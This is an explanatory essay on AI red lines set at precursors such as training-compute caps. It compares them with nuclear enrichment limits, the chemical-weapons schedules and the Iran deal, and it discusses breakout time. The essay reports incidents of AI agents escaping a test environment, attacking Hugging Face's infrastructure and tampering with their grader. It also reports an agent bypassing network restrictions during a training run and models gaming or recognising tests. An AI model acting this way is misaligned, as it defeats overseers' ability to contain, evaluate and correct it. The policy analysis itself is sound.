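# Red lines for AI set at precursors, such as training-compute thresholds

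## What is a precursor-based red line?

A precursor-based red line forbids a step towards a dangerous AI system, before anyone has built the system or it has done harm. Most proposals target very large training runs, the computations that turn raw data into a working AI model and can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. The usual precedent is nuclear arms control, in which governments restrict highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% of the isotope U-235) before a country assembles a bomb from it. Since 2023, researchers have drafted several treaties that would treat AI similarly.

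### From chips to harm

The danger that most worries the drafters of these treaties is an AI system that escapes human control. A limited version of this has already happened. In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of the closed environment meant to contain them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight on proposals to slow AI development, reports that hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that they tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. Most red-line proposals stem from the fear that a far more capable system could break out in the same way and that nobody could switch it off.

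Nobody can build such a system in a single step, and a rule could interrupt the process at any of these points:

| Point in the chain | What a rule there could forbid | What an inspector would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Making or selling chips suited to training | Who makes the chips and who buys them |
| Computing cluster | Gathering many such chips outside declared sites | Where the chips are |
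| Training run | Training with more than a set amount of computation | How much arithmetic the chips have done, and for what |
| Trained model | Building or keeping a model with a given dangerous capability | What the model can do |
| Deployment | Releasing the model to users, or putting it to work inside the company | Who is running it, and under what protections |
| Harmful act | The act itself, such as an attack on a power grid | What happened and who answers for it |

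People have proposed rules at both ends of this chain. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by members of an interdisciplinary research group, argues for a "hardwired pause" at the top, in which factories would stop making chips that can train new models and make only chips that run approved ones. Ordinary prohibitions on what people do with AI are at the bottom. *AI red lines*, a March 2025 World Economic Forum article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of one of the forum's expert councils, says that rules on use typically work through penalties after a violation.

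Penalties after the fact are little help against a system that its makers can no longer stop. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, makes this argument in *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work.) She argues that if a ban covers whatever AI could lead to human extinction, it cannot take effect until the damage is done and nobody is left to enforce it.

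An authority that sets a red line earlier in the chain of events leading to harm has more time to act and usually something easier to count. But it has less evidence to justify intervening, because a data center full of chips has not harmed anyone, and its owner may want it for weather forecasting or drug discovery.

### Compute, thresholds and caps

In this debate, a precursor is an input, activity or lesser capability that developers need to build a dangerous AI system, or that makes one much easier to build. Chips and training runs are precursors. So is a model that can do AI research without help, since its owner could use it to build a more dangerous model sooner.

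The precursor that gets the most attention is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations that a developer uses to train a model. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) instead measures how fast a chip works.

Training compute matters because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Today's models are huge collections of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. Developers have found that the error falls fairly predictably when they enlarge the model and give it more data, both of which require more computation.

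The link between training compute and capability is loose, though. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) names two drivers of progress, the large-scale use of specialised chips and improvements in algorithms. Algorithmic progress, meaning better algorithms and better data, keeps lowering the compute needed for a given capability. A FLOP count is therefore a proxy for the model's capabilities, which are what people care about.

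Lawmakers can use training compute to set either a trigger threshold or a compute cap. Above a trigger threshold, the developer has duties, such as reporting the run or testing the model, and may go ahead after meeting them. Only a compute cap is a red line, because nobody may train above it at all.

A capability threshold, by contrast, sets the limit by what testers find a model able to do, so it can't be applied until a model is at least partly trained. Several AI companies have written capability thresholds into their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's definition of one as a level of capability, fixed in advance, that signals more risk under the existing safeguards and a need to upgrade them. One of Anthropic's examples was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The definition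 did not require Anthropic to abandon a model that reached the threshold.

Confusingly, Anthropic also used "red line" for capabilities that called for a new and stricter set of safety measures, in the version of its policy described in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In most other settings, a red line is something one does not cross, whatever safety measures are in place. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used the term in its questions to experts to mean a threshold "defined in terms of unacceptable model capabilities regardless of mitigations". It added that no universally accepted definition exists.

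A red line applies "regardless of mitigations," so a developer who reaches one cannot continue by improving its safeguards, as it could at a capability threshold. A precursor-based red line also applies regardless of mitigations, but it limits the training run or the chips rather than the finished model's capabilities. It allows no exemption for promises about how the model will behave or how well its makers will guard it. Read strictly, the survey's definition would exclude compute caps, and Schuett and colleagues listed training compute thresholds as a separate type.

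### Red lines on uses and behaviour

Most red lines proposed so far are in the lower half of the table. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) surveys the field, from the pledges governments and companies made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to the companies' own policies and civil-society campaigns, and describes the thresholds as largely qualitative, capability-based or both.

An early and influential list came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that brings together leading scientists from China and Western countries. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), often called the Beijing statement, the participants proposed five lines in March of that year:

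- No AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless humans have explicitly approved the step and help to carry it out. Building a new system that is at least about as capable counts too.
- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
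- No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely to cross, or capable of crossing, any of the other lines.

All five concern what an AI system does or could do. Compute appears only in the plan for enforcing them, where the scientists asked governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. These are trigger thresholds, which let governments see who is building the most advanced systems while still allowing registered runs to proceed.

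The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, launched by two civil-society groups during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The signatories urge governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers deliberately endorsed no particular line and left the wording to scientists and diplomats. In their explanatory notes, they define red lines as prohibitions on AI "uses or behaviors" that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, and they group their examples into those two categories.

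A red line on uses restricts what people may do with AI. The organisers' examples include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, killing with autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, mass surveillance, passing off an AI system as a human, generating child sexual abuse material, and manipulating whole populations with superhuman persuasion. With a red line on behaviour, the restriction applies to the system's design. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, illustrates the difference with surveillance. A law can forbid people to use an AI system to watch public spaces, or it can require developers to make a system that will not do so even when a user asks.

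The call's examples of behaviour include self-replication without human authorisation, assistance with weapons of mass destruction, the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of them. The weapons example prohibits deployment, while those on self-replication and shutdown also prohibit development, which is earlier and stricter. Even so, a regulator cannot tell whether a model can replicate itself until there is a model to examine.

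Lines of this kind are also hard to define. The OECD site's article uses the example of "power-seeking". It is unclear whether the term covers a persuasive answer, or a system that gathers more computing power to reach a harmless goal set by its user. The same article considers self-replication more tractable because it involves observable actions. In the World Economic Forum's article, Russell and his co-authors face a similar problem with advice on weapons of mass destruction, since its effectiveness depends on the recipient's intent and background knowledge. Work on common numerical thresholds is under way, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports important uncertainties for cyberattacks and even scarcer data for biological risks.

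The distinction between behaviours and precursors is not entirely clear. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the lead organisers of the Global Call, has argued in an online discussion that red lines should also cover the precursors of the systems people fear, and that the line on self-improvement does this. A self-improving model matters because it could lead to such systems, even if it is not catastrophic itself.

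### Red lines on precursors

The idea of a compute cap goes back to at least 2023, when Hausenloy and colleagues suggested an international organisation to oversee a moratorium on AI development above a certain amount of computing resources. Miotti (2023) credited them and turned the suggestion into treaty language in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. His draft has both a compute cap and a lower trigger threshold. Above the cap, called the "Moratorium Threshold" and initially set at 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), states would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems, civilian or military. Above the trigger threshold, called the "Danger Threshold", developers would have to show that they follow regulations and safeguards such as outside audits.

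Miotti's draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) by name. The cap gives that ban a measurable threshold. The draft calls its thresholds imperfect proxies and provides for a review at least once a year, because algorithmic progress will let developers build dangerous systems with less compute.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has extended the approach to more of the steps in developing it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft defines "dangerous AI activities" as everything that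 substantially raises the risk of somebody creating a superintelligence, including "precursor steps" as well as the last one. Separate articles cover large training runs, clusters above a small size, AI chip production, and research into better algorithms.

A clause in the draft treaty's definitions requires the parties to assume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the training limits is aiming for superintelligence. Crossing the line is therefore an offence in itself, and nobody has to prove what the developer intended or what the model would have become.

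Only the treaty's own institutions can change these limits. Miotti's draft would let an international agency lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. The draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let two-thirds of an executive council authorise larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology. A company cannot exceed the limits by offering safeguards of its own, so they still count as red lines in the sense used here.

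Hernandez favors red lines at precursors but calls compute caps blunt proxies and expects company lawyers to look for loopholes. She would rather prohibit precursor capabilities, such as autonomous replication or the ability to acquire resources at scale. This again raises the problem of definition, and it is not obvious that any red line can avoid both difficulties. A number of FLOP is about as concrete as a red line can be, but a researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that prompted it.

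The World Economic Forum article lists clarity, obvious unacceptability, and universal application as the marks of a good red line. A compute cap is clear and could in principle apply everywhere, but a large training run is not obviously unacceptable. It might produce a model that speeds up medical research, one that escapes its makers, or, quite possibly, one that could do either. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes the related point that no narrow capability or mode separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones.

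Scher and colleagues, who support a cap, list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities and the costs to industry among the downsides of their plan. They would still set the cap low because, they argue, nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. The French Center for AI Safety, which helps run the Global Call, is more torn. *AI red lines*, a research agenda from the center, argues that any useful line has to come before the point of no return, which people may pass without noticing. But it acknowledges in a footnote that banning models at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would probably have been an error, even though caution was reasonable given what people knew then. A line set at a precursor will sometimes forbid things that would have turned out to be harmless, and people disagree about whether the extra warning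 time justifies that.

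## How do nuclear and chemical controls act on precursors, and does the comparison hold for AI?

Governments have controlled the ingredients of nuclear weapons since the 1950s, and a single treaty has covered those of chemical weapons since 1997. In both fields, they had to decide how many harmless uses to give up for earlier warning, as they would with AI. Most of the limits they set on precursors are thresholds above which owners must declare what they have and let inspectors in, and few are outright caps.

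### Enrichment and the 20% line

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. Nearly all the rest is U-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into centrifuges that spin so fast that the heavier molecules drift to the outside. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them, each passing richer gas to the next.

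Most power reactors need uranium enriched to only 3–5%, while weapon-grade uranium is usually enriched above 90%. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, this low-enriched fuel poses no proliferation threat, mainly because a chain reaction needs more material at lower enrichment, and a bomb would soon become too big to deliver.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, classes uranium enriched below 20% as low-enriched and uranium at 20% or above as "direct use" material, meaning that someone could make a bomb from it without enriching it further. But uranium's properties don't change abruptly at 20%. In *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (2016), Brown and Glaser trace the number to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who ran reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission and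 had to work out what fuel the country could safely export for foreign research reactors.

Hafstad reported an estimate that uranium with less than about 5% U-235 could not explode in any amount, and advice from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that 10% was unsuitable for any practical weapon. He therefore considered 10% "safe in any quantity". Between 10% and 20%, he also wanted to limit the total any one country held. His formula for the smallest amount that could produce a one-kiloton explosion was 2/C^1.7 kilograms, where C is the fraction of U-235. That gives about 31 kg at 20% and 2.3 kg at weapon grade. He said making a bomb from the 31 kg would "require the utmost ingenuity", but he did not call it impossible. He accepted 20% because using fuel at that level would add little to the cost of research reactors and barely reduce their usefulness.

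Governments kept the 20% line but forgot the limit on quantity. One popular type of reactor held 20–30 kg of uranium enriched to 20% in its core, so any country with two of them would have broken Hafstad's rule. In 1958 the United States gave up the 20% limit as well and began exporting weapon-grade fuel. It started developing low-enriched replacements only in the late 1970s, because of worries about proliferation.

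Experts still disagree about the enrichment limit for civil uranium. In 2024 Kemp and colleagues argued that uranium enriched to as much as 19.75%, just under the current 20% limit, could conceivably be used to make a weapon, and that the limit should fall to 10% or 12%. The Union of Concerned Scientists agrees that fuel just below 20%, which many planned reactors would use, poses the highest risk. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the argument unconvincing. They think the limit should come from weighing risks against benefits, and they criticize Kemp's group for almost completely dismissing how a lower limit would affect nuclear technology. After seventy years of work on a well-understood material, specialists still differ by up to a factor of two, so it would be odd to expect more agreement on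 a compute threshold in FLOP.

### What the inspectors count

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most states to build nuclear weapons, but it sets no maximum enrichment. A state may make highly enriched uranium if it declares the material and lets the IAEA check that none goes missing. It may also withdraw uranium from inspection for non-explosive military use, such as powering submarines, after making an arrangement with the agency. The 20% line mainly affects how closely inspectors watch, so it is a trigger threshold rather than a red line.

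Nuclear inspectors use a unit called the "significant quantity" to measure material that might go missing. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines it as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". One significant quantity is 25 kg of U-235 for highly enriched uranium (27.8 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment), 75 kg of U-235 for uranium enriched below 20%, and 8 kg for plutonium. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, and the agency warns against confusing them with critical masses, the minimum amounts that sustain a chain reaction. A bomb is also possible with less material. Brown and Glaser note that the uranium figure is 4 to 12 times what Hafstad's formula gives for a one-kiloton device.

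The IAEA then asks how long a state would need to turn stolen or diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. It calls this the conversion time. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA also set out how soon inspectors should notice that a significant quantity had gone:

| What the state starts with | Time to make the metal parts | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
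| The same materials as oxides or other pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals applied where the agency had not yet concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities. The conversion times pessimistically assume that the state has already built its secret workshops, practised with substitute materials and finished the rest of the bomb. They do not include the time needed for transport and final assembly.

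The agency meant the two columns to match roughly, so that inspectors would discover a theft at about the time the thief could turn the material into weapon parts. For metal they do not match, because detection is allowed a month and conversion takes no more than ten days. A state that had prepared everything else could have its parts ready before anyone counted the stock. Inspectors get a comfortable margin only if the country is kept at low enrichment, from which making the parts would take months. The IAEA now defines detection time more loosely, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on whichever route to a bomb inspectors think plausible for that country.

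### Nine tenths of the work

Highly enriched uranium leaves so little time because most of the effort comes early. Engineers measure that effort in separative work units (SWU), which depend on how much material a plant processes and how far it separates the isotopes. SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* gives the standard formula:

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) · ln((1 − x)/x)

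Enrichment turns F kilograms of uranium feed into P kilograms of enriched product and T kilograms of depleted waste ("tails"). The lowercase letters f, p and t are the fractions of U-235 in each. Because no uranium is lost, each kilogram of product requires (p − t)/(f − t) kilograms of feed.

Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, assume natural feed with 0.711% U-235 and tails with 0.3%. V is then 4.869 for the feed, 5.771 for the tails, 0.832 for uranium at 20% and 1.758 for uranium at 90%. Producing one kilogram at 90% takes 218.2 kg of feed and leaves 217.2 kg of tails, and the formula gives 192.9 SWU. A significant quantity takes 27.8 times as much, about 5,360 SWU, which is the figure they report.

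A plant that stops at 20% on the way to 90% uses 38.3 SWU for each kilogram of 20% uranium. Making one kilogram at 90% takes 4.63 kg of that uranium, if the last step leaves tails with the same U-235 content as natural uranium, so that the operator can feed them back in. Reaching 20% therefore takes 4.63 × 38.3, or 177.4 SWU, which is 92% of the total, and the last step takes the remaining 15.6 SWU. If the operator instead strips the tails of the last step down to 0.3%, reaching 20% takes 174.5 SWU, or 90% of the total, and the last step takes 18.5 SWU.

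The reason is the amount of U-238 the plant has to remove. In natural uranium, each kilogram of U-235 comes with about 140 kg of U-238. In uranium enriched to 20%, it comes with 4 kg, so the plant has already removed about 136 of the 140 kg.

The same calculation, with natural-assay tails after the stopping point, gives these figures for other levels:

| Enrichment | Uranium needed to make one significant quantity at 90% | Share of the separative work already done |
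|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 838 kg | 73% |
| 5% | 578 kg | 78% |
| 20% | 129 kg | 92% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% |
| 90% | 27.8 kg | 100% |

A large enough stock of ordinary reactor fuel has already had most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. Barzashka and Oelrich consider an enrichment plant just large enough to supply one big power reactor with fuel enriched to 3.3% U-235. If its owner switched to making weapons material, the plant could produce enough for about 20 bombs in a year from natural uranium. Starting from reactor fuel, it could produce enough for 52, or for 85 if the owner was willing to waste more of the U-235.

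### The 2015 Iran deal

Negotiators used this arithmetic in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the July 2015 agreement between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. They designed it around breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits. Building the bomb would take longer. American officials estimated that breakout time was two to three months before the deal, and they wanted to extend it to at least a year.

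No single number could guarantee that, so the deal set three main caps on enrichment:

- Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years.
- It would keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, also for 15 years.
- It would enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, for 10 years. It had installed about 19,000.

A rough calculation shows how the caps depend on each other. If each of the old machines does 0.9 SWU a year, together they do about 4,550. Starting from natural uranium, they would need 14 months to produce a significant quantity. Using the permitted 300 kg of hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium, would cut the remaining work to about 4,400 SWU, or just under a year.

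Without the stockpile cap, Iran could have saved up the 838 kg in the table above and finished in under four months with the same machines. If it had also been allowed to store uranium enriched to 20%, 129 kg would have cut the time to about five weeks. With all 19,000 centrifuges running, each of these times would have been just over a quarter as long. A real plant would need some extra weeks to rearrange its piping. The deal also restricted research on better centrifuges and let inspectors follow uranium from the mine onwards and monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

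The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran exceeded the stockpile cap and then the enrichment cap in July 2019. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, put the breakout time at one or two weeks. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium at 60%, enough for ten bombs if each takes 42 kg. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites that month. United Nations sanctions returned in September, and in October Iran declared that the deal no longer bound it.

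Supporters of similar limits for AI tend to blame the collapse of the Iran nuclear deal on politics rather than its design, which seems fair. The caps worked as calculated while both sides kept to them, and inspectors saw Iran exceed each one. But a breakout limit only gives other governments time. It cannot make them stay in the agreement or agree on how to use that time.

### The three chemical schedules

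Chemical weapons are a harder case than nuclear weapons because factories make many of the ingredients in thousands of tonnes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans the weapons completely. It defines a precursor as any reactant used at any stage in making a toxic chemical, which covers a large part of the chemical industry. Whether such a substance counts as a weapon depends mostly on its owner's purpose. A company may have toxic chemicals and their precursors for peaceful purposes if the types and amounts fit those purposes.

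Inspectors cannot look into every company's intentions, so an annex to the convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much legitimate use they have:

| Schedule | What it covers | Examples | Main quantity limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warfare agents and their closest precursors, with little or no peaceful use | Sarin; DF, which is one reaction away from sarin | A state may have at most 1 tonne of all of them together, for research, medicine or protection |
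| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk and have moderate commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | For precursors, declaration above 1 tonne a year at a plant and inspection above 10 tonnes |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Phosgene, for plastics; phosphorus trichloride, for pesticides and nerve agents | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year at a plant and inspection above 200 tonnes |

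Schedule 2 sets lower declaration thresholds for toxic chemicals than for precursors. For BZ, a drug that incapacitates people, a plant must declare any amount over 1 kg.

Only Schedule 1 contains a cap. The cap is a red line on precursors in the strict sense, because a state with 1 tonne of DF may not make more, however well it guards the material. The limits in Schedules 2 and 3 are trigger thresholds, so a pesticide factory that declares its phosphorus trichloride and admits inspectors can make any amount of it.

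Lists like these go out of date. The nerve agents known as Novichok were not on the schedules when attackers used one against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and member states added them the following year. Chlorine is still unlisted because cities use it to disinfect water, though international investigators have found that Syria's air force dropped it on towns. These attacks were still illegal because the treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Miotti's draft AI treaty likewise supports a broad ban with a measurable cap.

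### How far uranium and computing chips are alike

The best argument for the comparison is that advanced AI models need advanced chips, just as nuclear bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, and few people can make any of these. Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept this in *AI and the A-bomb*, although they think the differences matter more. They add that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most of it.

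The chip supply chain is narrower than the one for centrifuges. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It builds a few dozen a year and charges hundreds of millions of dollars for each. The special steels and carbon fibre in centrifuges usually have suppliers in the West, China and Russia. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A government would find it much harder to build its own version of ASML in secret.

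The comparison is weaker for how people use these inputs. Power stations run on uranium enriched to 3–5% and bombs need about 90%, so a limit in between inconveniences relatively few civil users. AI has no such gap between civil and harmful uses. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists synthesise new drugs and could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

In this respect AI chips are more like a Schedule 3 chemical, which industry buys in bulk and mostly uses harmlessly. If so, the chemical precedent supports registering and inspecting large training runs, but not forbidding them. People who want a compute cap can answer that they are mainly worried about a system nobody can control, however good its owner's intentions. A training run above the cap would then belong in Schedule 1, because there would be no safe way to use the result. This answer works only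 if they are right about such systems. People disagree about whether, and at what scale, training produces an uncontrollable AI, whereas everyone accepts that sarin kills.

Most of the chips also already belong to private companies. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models that companies built in 2023, and two that governments built. Iran's centrifuges, by contrast, belonged to one state, which put about two-thirds of them into storage and shipped some 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia before the main sanctions relief began. An AI agreement that worked the same way would have to start by taking chips from companies that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them, or by supervising how those companies used the chips.

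A fixed compute cap also weakens over time, because algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for the same result. The work needed to enrich uranium has not fallen in this way. A significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium takes about 5,360 separative work units (SWU), the same as in 1954, and better centrifuges only do that work faster.

Finally, AI models help to build other AI models by writing code for the next training run and suggesting experiments, whereas enriched uranium does not help to enrich more uranium. Models are also easy to copy. Klyman and Piliero point out that once a developer has released a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading, and that removing its safeguards is cheap. Iran could ship enriched uranium to Russia, but if it handed over a downloaded model, inspectors could not be sure that it had kept no copy.

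Progress towards a bomb is uneven, though people sometimes call it steady and contrast it with AI progress, which speeds up. In the enrichment figures above, going from 20% to 90% takes less than a tenth of the work. In both fields, less work remains than the progress so far would suggest, but for uranium a formula can be used to calculate how much less.

### Breakout time for AI

Writers on AI treaties have already borrowed the term "breakout time". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines it as how long a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities, or to carry out certain AI activities, probably in violation of an agreement.

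A proposal that appeared online in September 2026, shortly before a summit between the American and Chinese presidents, would base the whole limit on warning time. Its author argues that a pause should permit only models from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach grave danger, even if this excludes some models that are harmless in themselves. Grave danger means an AI that can improve itself without human help, or one that can help people carry out attacks with biological weapons. The author would be content with one real year of warning but asks for two or three because any estimate could be badly wrong.

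As in the Iran deal, several limits would work together. The most capable permitted model corresponds to the enrichment level, and the number of chips that any one organisation may own corresponds to the number of centrifuges. A stricter limit on one would allow a looser limit on the other. The author guesses that a pause that allowed GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship model, might have about the same breakout time as one that allowed only Anthropic's earlier Fable 5 but twice as many chips. The limits could also tighten. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge might order developers to delete the best permitted model and go back to the previous one.

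By the author's own estimates, this would be hard to achieve. At current rates of progress, the author expects fully self-improving AI in one to two years, which is already less than the target. Deleting the leading models would add only six to eight months, because nobody can recall the openly released models, and the author estimates that the best of these are that far behind. The total would then be roughly one and a half to two and a half years, and even this is optimistic because the researchers who built the deleted models would remember how they did it. Any further delay would have to come from reducing the number of chips and banning research on better algorithms.

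It is unclear whether anyone can estimate a breakout time for AI. Analysts could estimate Iran's because they had reasonable figures for how much material a bomb takes, how much Iran had, how much enrichment remained and how fast its centrifuges could do it. Part of that calculation carries over to AI. The time a cluster needs for a training run is the number of FLOP divided by the FLOP per second its chips achieve. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 FLOP/s at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a hidden cluster of 10,000 would need about 290 days to pass a limit of 10^26 FLOP. An inspectorate that knew roughly how many chips could be missing could schedule its visits around the time those chips would need, much as the IAEA does with uranium.

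But this is only the time needed to cross a compute threshold. The time needed to reach a dangerous system depends on how much training compute such a system requires, which nobody knows. If it requires 10^26 FLOP, the hidden cluster could train it in 290 days. If it requires 10^27, the same cluster would need eight years, or 290 days if someone found a method ten times as efficient. A team that starts from a permitted or stolen model may be able to skip most of this work, as Iran could with its stockpile of enriched uranium. Unlike with uranium, though, there is no table showing how much of the work a given model represents.

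In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the most detailed attempt to model the problem, the economist Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to stop improving their AI while one is six months ahead, a starting figure taken from outside the model. In the main example, if the follower secretly carried on, it would reach the leader's frozen level 12 months after the pause began, twice the original lead. The follower had been making about 81% of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas, and there is less to pick up as the gap closes.

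The 12-month figure is an input to the model. Gan takes it from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses it to calculate how much the follower must be copying. The result is sensitive to such assumptions. A follower with as much computing power as the leader and no need to copy would catch up in 4.4 months. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. They concern catching up with a rival, who may or may not be close to anything dangerous.

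The model does establish that warning time shrinks during a pause. Gan assumes that the pause freezes AI models but lets both countries keep adding chips, and that computing power doubles every six months. The follower's catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, even if both sides comply. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover cheating would find it in time at the start of the pause but not a year later. The Iran deal avoided this problem by capping centrifuges as well as the enrichment level. An AI agreement that capped the size of training runs but not chip purchases would lose warning time every month.

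## Why draw the line before a dangerous system exists?

Supporters of precursor limits argue mainly from timing. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it.
2. Their tests can miss a dangerous ability.
3. Once a dangerous model exists, people can steal it, copy it or put it to work inside the company before any authority acts.
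4. Some of the harm that could follow would be permanent.
5. Therefore, a limit that reliably prevents this harm has to apply before anyone trains the model.

Taken literally, this would rule out every training run, including one for a spam filter. To get a workable limit, supporters also have to assume that some precursor, such as training compute, tracks the danger reasonably well, and that the harmless projects it would block are worth giving up. Most critics dispute one of these two assumptions. The evidence for the four premises is also uneven.

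### What developers know before a training run

Scher and colleagues explain that nobody can tell from the numbers inside a trained model how it will act in situations unlike its training. Developers can forecast a larger model's average error, but they can't infer from that forecast whether the model will be able to break into a hospital's network.

Even when developers have a model to examine, they may need time to decide how dangerous it is. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its then-unreleased flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach "Critical" for cyberattacks, the top level in the company's safety policy. OpenAI placed Astra at that level on 1 September, more than three weeks later.

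A model's abilities also keep changing after the main training run. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from later techniques, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it do more computation before it answers. A test result can therefore go out of date without another large run. This makes capabilities harder to know in advance, but it is also a problem for supporters of a compute cap, since a cap on training may not catch these later improvements.

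Developers can test a model during training, and an authority could order them to stop when warning signs appear, which somewhat weakens the case for drawing the line earlier. But they would still be exposed to whatever the model does before then. In September 2026, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI reported that an agent had got past the network restrictions on a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, but a rule that applies only after tests at the end of training can't prevent incidents like this.

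### How tests go wrong

Testers see only what a model does in the test. If the model recognises the test and behaves differently, or finds a shortcut to a good score, the testers learn little about what it would do elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that both behaviours have become more common, and that testing could miss dangerous capabilities before a company releases a model.

Tests also have more ordinary faults. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes several problems with benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models all score near the top, and one score may combine several abilities. Even an accurate result shows only that an ability exists, not how likely anyone is to cause harm with it or how much harm they could cause. The workshop's participants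 were more hopeful about open-ended tests that resemble real conditions, such as the simulated computer networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses.

These faults can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. So there is good evidence that capability tests are unreliable, but much less evidence about how often they miss a serious danger.

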